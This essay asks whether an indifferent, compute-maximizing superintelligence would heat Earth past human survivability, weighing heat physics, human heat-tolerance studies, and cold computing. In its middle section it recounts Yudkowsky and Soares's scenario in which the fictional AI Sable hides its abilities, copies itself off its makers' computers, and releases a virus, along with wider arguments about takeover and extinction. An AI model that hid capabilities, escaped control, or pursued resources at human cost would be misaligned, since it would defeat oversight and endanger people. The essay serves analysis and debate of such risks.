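# Would a Compute-Maximizing AI Run Earth's Surface Hot?

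## How a planet loses heat, and how much heat people can survive

A compute-maximizing AI is a hypothetical AI whose aims are best served by performing as many computations as possible, either as soon as possible or in total. Some writers ask what such an AI would do with Earth if it were far more capable than people. They usually assume that it is also indifferent to whether humans survive. One answer is that it would let the planet heat up so that it could run more machines. Computers turn electricity into heat, and a planet can shed heat only by radiating it to space. A hot surface radiates far more than a cool one, so a hotter Earth could carry more computers. Other answers are that the AI would keep its computers cold, or would build most of them away from Earth. The dispute depends on fairly simple physics of heat, and what it means for people depends on how much warming a human body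 can take.

### From electricity to radiation

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, whereas a motor can store some energy by lifting a weight. The processor charges and discharges tiny capacitors billions of times a second, and the resistance of its transistors and wires turns that energy into heat. Signals leaving the machine carry away a negligible share, so a server that draws one kilowatt warms a room as much as a one-kilowatt heater. The least heat that erasing one bit can release at temperature T is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

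Most other uses of energy also end as heat, though less directly. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the second law of thermodynamics, under which a process that turns energy E into useful work with efficiency η gives off the rest, (1 − η)E, as heat. They put that share at half or more for the world's energy system. Friction and electrical resistance later turn most of the useful work into heat too, so Balbi and Lingam reasonably count waste heat as roughly equal to all the energy consumed. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969, "All the energy used by man is transformed into heat."

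Earth loses heat to space as radiation, mostly infrared. Air and water can move heat around the planet, but space is nearly a vacuum, so it can't carry heat away by contact. If Earth gains more heat than it radiates, it warms and radiates more until the two flows match. In a steady state, the planet must radiate all the sunlight it absorbs plus the heat its machines release from fuels and nuclear reactions.

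The heat a surface radiates rises steeply with its temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power from each square metre of an ideal black surface as σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). At 300 K, a warm day, the surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. At 500 K, about the temperature of a hot oven, it radiates 3,544, nearly eight times as much for a temperature two thirds higher. The argument for a hot Earth relies on this fourth-power increase, although real surfaces emit somewhat less than ideal ones.

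The amount of sunlight Earth absorbs is well known. *The physics of climate change* (2018) starts with the 1,360 watts per square metre that arrive at Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth reflects about 30% of this. Its surface area is four times that of the disc that intercepts the sunlight, so it absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre of surface, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts across all 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres.

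Balbi and Lingam put world energy consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, a steady rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the planet, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Absorbed sunlight is about 6,000 times larger. The extra warming from human greenhouse gases, at 2.7 watts per square metre, is also much larger than the direct heat of engines and power stations. But Budyko expected heat from human energy use to rival the Sun's within two hundred years at the growth rates of the 1960s. At 2% a year, roughly the average Balbi and Lingam give for the industrial era, it would take about 440 years.

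To turn machine heat into degrees of warming, they use a one-line model:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

On the left, S is the incoming sunlight, A is the fraction reflected, and Q is the machine heat per square metre. On the right, T is the surface temperature, and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that escapes to space. Earth's surface averages about 288 K and radiates about 390 watts per square metre, of which about 240 escapes, so today's τ is near 0.6. A black body radiating 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of 255 K, and the difference between that and 288 K is the greenhouse effect.

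The model is crude. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, with a projected 1.2 watts per square metre of machine heat, it gives 0.36 to 1.8 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in a full climate simulation. That is decent agreement, but the model's range is so wide that some agreement was likely. The bigger weakness is that the model keeps τ fixed, although a hotter atmosphere holds more water vapour and lets less heat out. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat their warming figures as underestimates.

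Solar-powered machines are a partial exception, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The only new heat comes from sunlight that a dark panel absorbs and a paler surface would have reflected. If perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels covered the entire planet, oceans included, they would yield 340 watts of electricity per square metre and add only about 100 watts per square metre of heat. The model still puts the resulting warming at about 27 degrees. An AI could get more power on Earth only by using fuels and nuclear reactions, or by beaming in sunlight that now misses the planet, and all of that power would add heat.

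### The chip, the radiator and the air

The "temperature" of a hot Earth can mean three different things. The junction temperature is that of the working transistors inside a chip. The radiator temperature is that of the surface that finally sends the heat to space. The third is the temperature of the air and ground where people live, which can differ from both. In a data centre today, the junctions may be at 80 °C while the air outside is at 15 °C. The centre's heat goes into the air or a river, and the land, sea and atmosphere act as its radiator.

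Heat flows on its own only from hotter things to colder ones, so a chip normally has to be hotter than the surface that radiates its heat. A heat pump, such as the one in a household refrigerator, uses work to move heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, so the chip can be cooler than the radiator. The pump's work also turns into heat, which the radiator has to lose too.

A hot radiator does not strictly require hot ground. A black panel at 400 K, raised on insulating supports and facing the sky, would radiate about 1,450 watts per square metre while the soil beneath it stayed much cooler. This works badly in the open air, because wind carries heat off the panel and the atmosphere absorbs much of its infrared. The distinction still matters, because the Stefan-Boltzmann law applies to the radiator's temperature, while the survival of electronics depends on their junction temperature and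 the survival of people depends on the air temperature.

### How much heat people can survive

A resting adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat and must shed it to keep a core temperature near 37 °C. In cool air, the skin loses heat to its surroundings. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body absorbs heat from it, and only the evaporation of sweat can still cool the body. Sweat evaporates less readily in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to the danger. Researchers often use the wet-bulb temperature instead, which is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in air of a given temperature and humidity.

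Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, turned this into a limit. Human skin sits at about 35 °C. If the wet-bulb temperature is also 35 °C, even a body drenched in sweat cannot cool its skin below that, so it cannot shed the heat it produces, and its core warms until the person dies. The limit is usually given as six hours of exposure. Sherwood and Huber calculated that such conditions would begin to occur with about 7 °C of global warming, and that at 11 to 12 °C they would reach the regions where most people now live. Later, more detailed climate models, reviewed in *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, put the first occasional cases at 3 to 4 °C, around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia. Some coastal weather stations have already recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C, according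 to *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance*.

The 35 °C figure was calculated for an idealised person who sweats without limit, wears no clothing and is not exerting themselves. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University put young, healthy volunteers in a climate chamber, had them do light physical activity, and raised the heat or humidity in steps until their core temperature began to climb and would not level off. Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought* reports that this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of 30 to 31 °C in humid air, and at only 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air. *Utility of the Heat Index in defining the upper limits*, a related analysis from the same project by Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2022), covered 27 volunteers who each went through two to six trials. These results don't refute the theoretical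 limit, because the volunteers were moving about in ordinary indoor airflow. They were also not acclimatised to heat, as the Penn State researchers note in *Why not 35 C*.

Such tests find the point where core temperature starts to rise, which may not be the point where a person would eventually die. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They first raised humidity in steps to find the turning point for 12 volunteers, which averaged a wet-bulb temperature of about 32.3 °C. Then they brought each person back for up to nine hours slightly above it (33.7 °C) and, on another day, slightly below it (30.9 °C). Above the turning point, core temperature rose continuously, fast enough to cause heat stroke within 10 hours. In those sessions the air was at 42 °C with 57% humidity, and many volunteers could not finish, according to the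 University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Below the turning point, core temperature also rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. So the threshold is real, but it looks more like a sharp change in how fast core temperature rises than a border between safety and death. On a planet that stays hot day and night, the slow rise may be nearly as bad as the fast one.

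In *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, Cheng, McCahon and colleagues gave young adults in Sydney seven days of heat training, then sat them for up to three hours at a time in three climates with a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C: 38 °C with 81% humidity, 46 °C with 46%, and 54 °C with 26%. They stopped each trial at a core temperature of 39 °C or earlier, and projected when it would reach 40.5 °C, the threshold for heat stroke. The hotter climates were more dangerous despite having the same wet-bulb temperature. Heat stroke would have come about three hours sooner at 46 °C than at 38 °C, and about four hours sooner at 54 °C than at 38 °C. People can sweat only so much, and very hot air heats the skin faster than sweat can cool it.

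Models that include these limits of the body give lower thresholds, especially for older people. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the highest survivable wet-bulb temperature at 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on humidity and sun. A study from April 2026 applied a model of this type to six past heatwaves, including Phoenix in 2023 and Larkana, Pakistan, in 2015. None reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and Phoenix peaked at about 24 °C, yet all six exceeded the modelled limit for survival, according to the University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026). For people over 65, all six exceeded the limit in full sun, and Phoenix and Larkana exceeded it even in shade. Larkana also exceeded it for 18- to 35-year-olds in the sun, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable*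 (2026). These results apply to someone who stays outside for six hours, and most residents survived partly because they did not.

*HomoTherm*, however, compares four models of human heat exchange, and three of them put the survivable limit above 37 °C wet-bulb. The classic calculation holds the skin at 35 °C, but if the skin and core are allowed to warm, the body can still lose heat to more humid air. The physics is sound, but the Sydney volunteers were still heading for heat stroke at 35 °C, even though they were young, seated and acclimatised, so the higher limit is hard to rely on for a whole population.

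The disagreement over a few degrees of wet-bulb temperature does not matter much for the question of a hot Earth. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* found in simulations that once the air reaches 50 °C, a person doing minimal daily activity cannot keep a stable body temperature for six hours, however dry the air is. That is 323 K, only 35 degrees above the present global average. Widespread trouble starts much earlier, at Sherwood and Huber's 12 degrees of warming, which is a change of about 4% on the kelvin scale and would raise the radiation from a black surface by only 18%. Food supplies might fail before the heat itself becomes unsurvivable. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which a rapid warming of about 6 degrees causes a global collapse of biodiversity.

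All these limits are for people without artificial cooling, and some people could survive longer in places colder than the global average. Still, ordinary chips already work with junctions about 70 degrees hotter than the Earth's average surface, and some specialised electronics run hotter than 500 K. If the average surface temperature rose from today's 288 K to 500 K, most of humanity would be in mortal danger after about an eighteenth of the rise. After a sixth, the average would be about 50 °C, and people could live in the open only where the air stayed well below that.

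## The case that an indifferent AI would run Earth hot

The best-known people to argue that AI could overheat Earth are Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in interviews around its release. The "it" is superintelligence, meaning an AI better than every human at every mental task. They think building one with present methods would cause human extinction, and that heat is one of several ways this could happen.

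### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

The book's main scenario follows a fictional AI named Sable, which hides its abilities, copies itself to computers its makers do not control, and releases a virus that leaves humanity dependent on its medical help. Sable later develops fusion reactors and tiny molecular machines. Johnson (2026), a technical writer, says in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* that near the end, fusion plants multiply until Earth is as hot as factories can stand, which is too hot for people. The oceans boil off as coolant, and Earth's matter eventually becomes factories, solar panels and computers. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this as a precise forecast. Johnson notes that they compare humanity to an Aztec warrior facing a gun for the first time, who could not have guessed how it would kill him.

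Yudkowsky was blunter in *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), an episode of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork. He described Earth's ability to radiate heat as a physical limit. If an AI's fusion plants and computing centres kept expanding, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense," as Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* reported. He argued more generally that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect."

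A month later, in Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), he described three routes to extinction. People might die as a side effect of what the AI builds, because it uses their bodies as fuel or raw material, or because it wants to stop them from using nuclear weapons or building a rival AI. Overheating is one of the side effects, caused by self-copying factories multiplying until the planet is too hot. But Yudkowsky also listed blocking out the Sun, which would freeze the planet. His claim is therefore that industry on this scale, run without regard for people, would make Earth either too hot or too cold for them to live on.

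Soares made much the same point about that range in November 2025 on The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and ecology. He said that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable" and that the planet's habitable zone is "very narrow for humans." He gave no temperature, but the remark fits the limits of human heat tolerance well.

Both men argued that Earth can lose heat only so fast, that an AI's industry would grow up to that limit, and that people would die on the way. This argument requires only an AI that doesn't bother to prevent the warming. In these statements neither man appealed to the fourth-power law, which supports the stronger claim that the AI would gain a great deal by letting the temperature rise.

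### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI can build industry that expands itself, with machines making more machines and no need for human labour.
2. Fusion can supply this industry with as much energy as it can use.
3. On Earth, the industry runs into the limit on heat removal before it runs short of fuel, materials or land.
4. Machines can work at temperatures that kill people.
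5. The AI has no reason to stop at the temperature people can stand.

Physics and existing engineering support the claim that machines tolerate more heat than people, and physics guarantees some limit on heat removal. The other claims in the list are guesses about technology or motive, some better than others.

Self-expanding industry already exists in nature. Yudkowsky gives the example of grass, which is in effect a solar-powered factory that copies itself. Nobody knows whether machines of metal and silicon could do the same, or how quickly. The essay *the industrial explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, and argues that the incentives to start this process will be huge, because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease. If that is right, people might start the expansion themselves, long before any AI took control of it.

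Growth of this kind could produce dangerous heat from a small start. Ten doublings would multiply humanity's present energy use by a thousand, to about 40 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam's one-line model predicts 11 degrees of warming at that level, close to the warming at which Sherwood and Huber expected lethal heat in the regions where most people live. Ten doublings would take about 350 years at 2% annual growth, but ten years for an automated industry that doubled every year.

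The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks such speeds are unrealistic. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on how everybody dies. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. He argues that intelligence does not remove material bottlenecks, and that moving enough matter around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time.

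A rough calculation supports him on timing. A current AI server rack gives off about 100 watts per kilogram. Racks emitting 40 watts per square metre over the whole planet would weigh about 200 billion tonnes, not counting the power stations. That is about as much as humanity now mines, quarries and harvests in two years. Needing so much material is a serious obstacle to a hot Earth by 2030. It matters less over a longer period, because mining would grow along with the rest of industry, machines might need much less mass per watt, and the crust has plenty of silicon, iron and aluminium.

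The argument also depends on fusion, or an equally good energy source, because the sunlight that reaches Earth limits how much power solar panels on the ground can supply. The Sun and the hydrogen bomb prove that fusion works, and seawater holds a very large supply of fuel, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. A superintelligence with time to experiment would probably be able to build a working reactor, though this isn't certain.

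The claim that heat removal would be the first limit depends on the two claims before it, that the AI has abundant fusion power and factories that build factories. If it has both, it can get around many shortages by using more energy, for instance to mine poorer ores or recycle scrap. All of that energy ends up as heat, so solving each shortage this way brings the AI closer to the heat limit, which it can't remove by using more energy. It could perhaps move some heat off the planet, for example to hot radiators in orbit, but that would be a large engineering project. If fusion turns out to be hard or materials stay scarce, growth may stall while the planet is still cool.

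The premise about machines is the best supported, since chips already work at temperatures no person could survive. But Johnson's summary of the book refers to what factories can withstand, and factories also contain motors, lubricants, seals and plastics. An AI could redesign all of these for a hot planet, but it couldn't keep today's factories running in air as hot as an oven.

### How much more heat a hot planet can shed

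The possible gain is easiest to see on an ideal Earth: a black sphere with no atmosphere that absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Its heat budget, the heat per second that machines can add at a steady surface temperature, is

Q = σT⁴ − 240

in watts per square metre. Multiplying by Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres gives the budget for the whole planet.

| Surface temperature | Radiated, W/m² | Heat budget, W/m² | Whole planet, W | Compared with 300 K |
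|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 459 | 219 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 851 | 611 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 1,098 | 858 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,452 | 1,212 | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 3,544 | 3,304 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 15 |

Between 300 K and 500 K, the power the surface radiates rises 7.7 times, but the machines' heat budget rises 15 times. The budget grows faster because the planet must also radiate the sunlight it absorbs, which stays at 240 watts per square metre at any temperature. That uses up 52% of what the surface can radiate at 300 K but less than 7% at 500 K, and the rest is available for the machines' heat.

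The factor of 15 therefore depends on the starting temperature. It would be 22 if measured from 288 K, Earth's present average, and infinite if measured from 255 K, because a black planet at that temperature radiates only enough heat to balance the sunlight it absorbs, leaving no capacity for waste heat from machines. The absolute budgets are a safer guide. They are about 84,000 times humanity's present energy use at 500 K and about 5,600 times at 300 K. An industry that doubled every year would grow from the smaller budget to the larger in slightly less than four years.

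A real planet has a smaller budget because its atmosphere traps heat. If the same fraction of surface radiation escaped as today, the budget would be only about 40 watts per square metre at 300 K and about 1,900 at 500 K. The greenhouse effect therefore shrinks both budgets but increases the hot planet's relative advantage, to more than 45 times the cool planet's budget. But a hotter ocean would put more water vapour into the air, which would reduce the fraction that escapes. The 1,900 figure is therefore too high for any planet that still has its oceans, and an AI would have to deal with the water before it could reach the figures in the table.

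In the book, the oceans boil off as coolant, and they could absorb an enormous amount of heat. They hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average of roughly 4 °C. Heating all of it to 100 °C would take about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and evaporating it would take about six times as much again. Machines giving off 1.7 × 10¹⁸ watts would take about ten years to heat the water and sixty more to evaporate it, even if no heat escaped to space. So an AI in a hurry could exceed the steady heat budget for decades by pumping its waste heat into the sea. It could do this only once, and the steam would stay on the planet and trap heat, making it much harder to radiate heat later.

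More heat also doesn't necessarily mean more computing. The heat budget has to cover waste heat from power stations as well as from chips, and hot machines may do less computing per joule than cool ones. The table therefore gives an upper limit on how much computing an AI could gain by running Earth hot.

### Whether an AI would want it

Soares argues that an AI would choose to use this budget, which can't be settled by physics. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals are served by the same means, which he called central to his case in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). More energy, more computers and more time to think help with almost any goal, so the AI "keeps on building more infrastructure" until people can no longer live on the planet. On this view, an AI could behave like a compute-maximizing one for a long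 while without valuing computation for its own sake.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that people often decide they have enough. Soares replied that a person who has had enough of work then wants something else, such as time with family, and doesn't lie down in a dark room for the rest of their life. He added that people with modest ambitions would mostly still accept a billion dollars or a genie's wishes, and that companies train laziness out of their AIs because it doesn't sell. This makes it plausible that a powerful AI would keep wanting more of something, but it doesn't show that heating Earth is a good way to get it. An AI able to cover the planet with fusion plants could probably build elsewhere too, and might prefer to.

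The argument also assumes that the AI does not care whether humans survive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence built with today's understanding would very likely pursue the wrong goals. The online supplement to "Its Favorite Things", the fifth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem" and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

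Soares allowed on Clearer Thinking that some concern for human-like things might survive training. He compared it to people's concern for wolves, which they bred into dogs because dogs suited them better. He meant this as a warning, but it also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would run Earth hot. Dogs need a livable climate as much as wolves do, and an AI that wanted to keep altered humans would likewise have to keep part of the planet cool, unless it altered them so much that they no longer had bodies like ours.

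The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different doubt. Johnson reports his argument that an AI that cares nothing for people might still be averse to risk, and so prefer a guaranteed share of resources through cooperation to a gamble on taking over the world. That could keep Earth cool while humans could still resist. Once they couldn't, heating Earth would no longer mean giving up a safe deal, and the AI's choice would depend only on its own preferences or how much it would have to give up to spare people.

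The most direct discussion of the physics and the motive together took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. One user asked whether a specific model lay behind the frequent talk of advanced AIs "boiling the oceans". Another used the Stefan-Boltzmann law to calculate that, ignoring the greenhouse effect, a thousandfold increase in human energy use would raise Earth's temperature from 254 K to 264 K. This user expected water vapour, carbon dioxide and methane to make the real warming worse, and noted that Kokotajlo had thought growth on this scale likely in the 2030s.

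Another participant estimated the heat from advanced nanotechnology, which might use 10 kilowatts per kilogram. At that rate, 16 kilograms for each of 10 billion people would give off enough heat to melt the polar ice caps. Boiling the oceans would take a couple more orders of magnitude. The participant thought an AI's demand for energy could easily reach that level, but doubted that AIs would want to boil the oceans.

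The numbers are roughly right. Sixteen kilograms each comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 3 watts per square metre. That is about as much as the present extra warming from greenhouse gases, and it would slowly melt the ice. A hundred times as much is about 310 watts per square metre. That would heat an airless black Earth to only 41 °C, but with today's greenhouse effect the surface would reach about 82 °C, and the additional water vapour could plausibly supply the remaining warming.

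In a longer reply in the same discussion, one participant accepted that fusing ordinary hydrogen would release enough energy to boil the oceans, and that doing so "makes sense" for a technologically mature civilisation trying to expand its energy and computing as fast as possible. Fission would not be enough, according to a later comment, because the world's fissile fuel holds only about ten times the energy of its fossil fuels. The participant still expected the oceans to survive, mainly because boiling them would save so little time compared with going straight to space and building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Boiling the oceans might bring the swarm forward by several years at most, with a median guess of several days. The participant also expected human preferences to carry some weight even after an AI takeover, and better means of negotiation to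 have ended serious conflict by the time anyone could boil an ocean.

These last two expectations are as speculative as anything in Yudkowsky and Soares, and the first is by definition false of an indifferent AI. The point about time is harder to dismiss, because it applies to an AI that cares only about computing. But the estimate of several days assumes that industry in space could grow very fast with little help from Earth. If that industry first needed decades of launches, running Earth hot could remain useful for much longer. The writer also made an exception for an AI in a conflict, or one with very large ambitions and little patience. An AI racing a rival for control of the solar system might care a great deal about a head start of a few months.

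## The case for keeping computers cold

A cold computer can in principle do more computing per joule than a hot one. If energy is scarce, running computers on a planet at 500 K is therefore wasteful.

### Why erasing a bit costs less in the cold

The argument starts from the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. This minimum is lower in colder surroundings because each joule of heat raises their entropy more.

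The Landauer limit is 4.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased at 500 K, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ at 300 K and about 10⁻²² at 10 K. A computer at the limit could therefore erase thirty times as many bits per joule at 10 K as at 300 K.

Refrigeration can't deliver this saving. Suppose a chip runs at 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, in surroundings at 300 K. At the Landauer limit, each erasure releases about a quarter as much heat as it would at 300 K. But even a perfect heat pump needs 300/77 − 1, or 2.9, joules of work to move each joule of that heat into the surroundings. Together, the erasure and the pumping use exactly k × 300 × ln 2, the same as for a chip at 300 K, and the total is the same for any chip temperature. The minimum energy per erasure therefore depends on the radiator's temperature, so an AI on a 500 K Earth could not get below the 500 K minimum by putting its processors in freezers.

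### What cold does for real transistors

Today's chips operate far above the Landauer limit. A transistor gate with a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad, charged to 0.7 volts, stores about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, nearly ten thousand times the limit at 300 K. That energy, ½CV², depends on the capacitance C and the voltage V but not on temperature. *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) gives nearly the same energy use for CMOS, the standard kind of chip, at any temperature at which it works. Cooling saves a lot of energy only if engineers redesign the chip to run at the lower voltage that cold makes possible.

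Transistors leak more current when they are hot. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier blocks the current, but a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over it. This leakage shrinks exponentially as the barrier grows, but more slowly at higher temperatures. In the standard theory, cutting the current tenfold takes a change in gate voltage of at least (kT/q) ln 10, where q is the charge of the electron (Beall, Rimal et al., 2026, *DC Cryogenic Modeling of Open-Source SkyWater 130 nm MOSFETs at 77 K*). That minimum is about 15 millivolts at 77 K, 60 at 300 K and 99 at 500 K.

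Suppose a designer wants a transistor's current in the off state to be a hundred thousand times smaller than its current at the point where it turns on. This takes 300 millivolts at 300 K and 500 millivolts at 500 K. Keeping to 300 millivolts on a 500 K planet would mean about a hundred times as much leakage. The actual leakage would be even higher, because the voltage at which a transistor turns on also drops as the transistor warms.

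Real transistors follow the theory fairly well. In *The future is frozen*, Saligram, Raychowdhury and Datta (2023) measured about 65 millivolts per tenfold change in current at 300 K and 22 at 77 K. Beall and colleagues note that the improvement stops below about 50 K, partly because the energy levels in real silicon have blurred edges. Cooling an ordinary transistor from 77 K to 4 K therefore improves it little, although the Landauer limit falls by a factor of 19.

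If the supply voltage could fall in proportion to temperature, the energy of each switching event would fall with the square of the voltage, by a factor of 15 between 300 K and 77 K. Engineers have achieved part of this reduction. IBM's *High performance nanosheet technology optimized for 77 K* (2023) reports transistors that perform about as well at 77 K and 0.3 to 0.4 volts as at 300 K and 0.75 volts. By the ½CV² formula, the lower voltage cuts the switching energy by a factor of 3.5 to 6.

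Cold also lowers the resistance of a chip's wires. Kang and Yu, in *Design-Technology Co-optimization for Cryogenic Tensor Processing Unit*, take the wiring's resistivity at 77 K to be 0.6 times its room-temperature value. Signals then travel faster, or the designer can make the wires narrower, which reduces their capacitance and so the energy needed to charge them. In their simulated memory, narrower wires cut the energy of an operation from 25 to 20 picojoules and slowed it by less than 2%.

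Cold computing dates back to at least the 1980s, when the ETA-10 supercomputer used liquid nitrogen to run its chips at about 90 K, doubling their performance, according to Saligram and colleagues. In *Optimized Cryo-CMOS Technology*, He, Xin and colleagues (2024) adjusted a 28-nanometre manufacturing process for 77 K and reported a 20% faster test circuit and 37% lower power for a computing system. Saligram and colleagues simulated a whole processor, a common Arm design, using models fitted to their measurements. In the simulation, the processor at 100 K could run 56% faster at its normal voltage, or match its room-temperature speed at half the voltage with up to 3.7 times the performance per watt.

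### What refrigeration costs

On today's Earth, keeping a chip at 77 K requires a refrigerator, which Kang and Yu estimate draws roughly ten times as much power as the chip, compared with 2.9 times for a perfect refrigerator. A cold chip must therefore use about one-eleventh as much energy as a warm one to break even. The 37% reduction that He and colleagues report would leave total energy use at nearly seven times what it is at room temperature.

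Kang and Yu's own design, a simulated AI chip running a small neural network, barely broke even. With equal memory at both temperatures, the task took 127.6 microjoules at 300 K and 12.3 at 70 K, but refrigeration raised the cold total to 123.7, a saving of 3%. They also report a saving of more than 40% with cooling included, but that compares the cold chip with a warm one that had a third as much memory and had to keep fetching data from elsewhere.

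*SupeRBNN* (2023) reports that cooling a chip to 77 K takes a similar amount of power, 9.65 times the chip's own, but gives a more favorable figure for energy efficiency, about 1.5 times that of room-temperature chips. If this efficiency is meant to include the refrigerator, the chip itself would have to use about one-sixteenth as much energy as a room-temperature chip, a larger reduction than even Kang and Yu's simulation achieved.

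Milder cooling may be more efficient. Saligram and colleagues found up to four times the performance per watt at 150 K, where a perfect refrigerator needs only one watt for each watt of chip power. If the refrigerator needed three times the ideal power, as Kang and Yu assume, the chip and refrigerator together would use four watts per watt of chip power, which would cancel the gain. At 100 K, the same refrigerator would need six watts per watt of chip power, and the system would use almost twice as much energy as a warm one.

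Superconducting logic runs at about 4 K, using circuits that carry current without resistance. In the simulations in *SupeRBNN*, it was 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than cold CMOS, even with cooling counted. If that held for general computing, an AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips cold, but not to keep Earth cold. A perfect refrigerator needs 74 watts to move each watt of heat from 4 K to 300 K, and 124 watts to move it to 500 K. Each operation would therefore take about two thirds more energy on a 500 K planet than on a 300 K one, but the heat budget would be fifteen times as large, so the AI could still prefer a surface too hot for humans to live on.

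### Computers around a star

Cold costs nothing far from the Sun, so the best case for cold computing comes from people who study what advanced civilisations might build there. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out the most computing that a shell or swarm of collectors around a star could do. Such a structure soon has to radiate as much power as it absorbs, because it has nowhere to store a star's output for long. The maximum number of bits it can erase each second is

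r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

where L is the star's power, T is the temperature of the radiators and T\* is that of the star's surface. The middle term is the power divided by the Landauer cost of one erasure. The last is the share of the starlight that an ideal engine can turn into useful work, which is about 95% for radiators at 300 K around a star like the Sun.

The factor of 4/3 comes from the entropy of radiation. Each square metre of a black surface at temperature T sheds (4/3)σT³ of entropy per second, a third more than the Stefan-Boltzmann law's σT⁴ divided by T. Wright explains the difference by imagining a very cold radiator that warms up in small steps as the computer gives it more heat. The first joules leave at a low temperature, where each carries more entropy, and only the last leave at T. Adding up the steps gives (4/3)σT³. The Landauer limit holds at every step,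 but the machine as a whole erases a third more bits than its final temperature would suggest.

If building material is unlimited, the best structure under Wright's formula is the largest and coldest possible. The formula also weakens the case for the Matrioshka brain, a popular design of nested shells in which outer computers run on the waste heat of inner ones. At the Landauer limit, the inner shells add no computation, because the total depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost radiator.

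Material is probably limited, though, and cold radiators have to be huge. Moving the shell outwards cools the radiators, but computing grows only as the fourth root of the shell's area, so doubling the computing takes sixteen times the material. With very little material, Wright finds that the best place is close to the star, where the machines might be near melting. He concludes that real structures of this kind would probably be quite hot.

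In *Slysh haloes* (August 2026), Garrett accepts these scalings but doubts that material would be the main constraint. He proposes that astronomers look for swarms of computers at about 5 to 28 K, which he names after V. I. Slysh, who argued for cold structures in 1985. Under Wright's formula, the rate of computing for a given amount of starlight is roughly proportional to 1/T, so Garrett calculates a thirtyfold gain from lowering the temperature from 300 K to 10 K. An object warmed only by the Sun settles at about 28 K at 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun and 12 K at 550 times. Sunlight is very weak there, but each panel needs no more area to collect it than to radiate it away as heat. Some superconductors would also work without refrigeration from about nine times Earth's distance outward.

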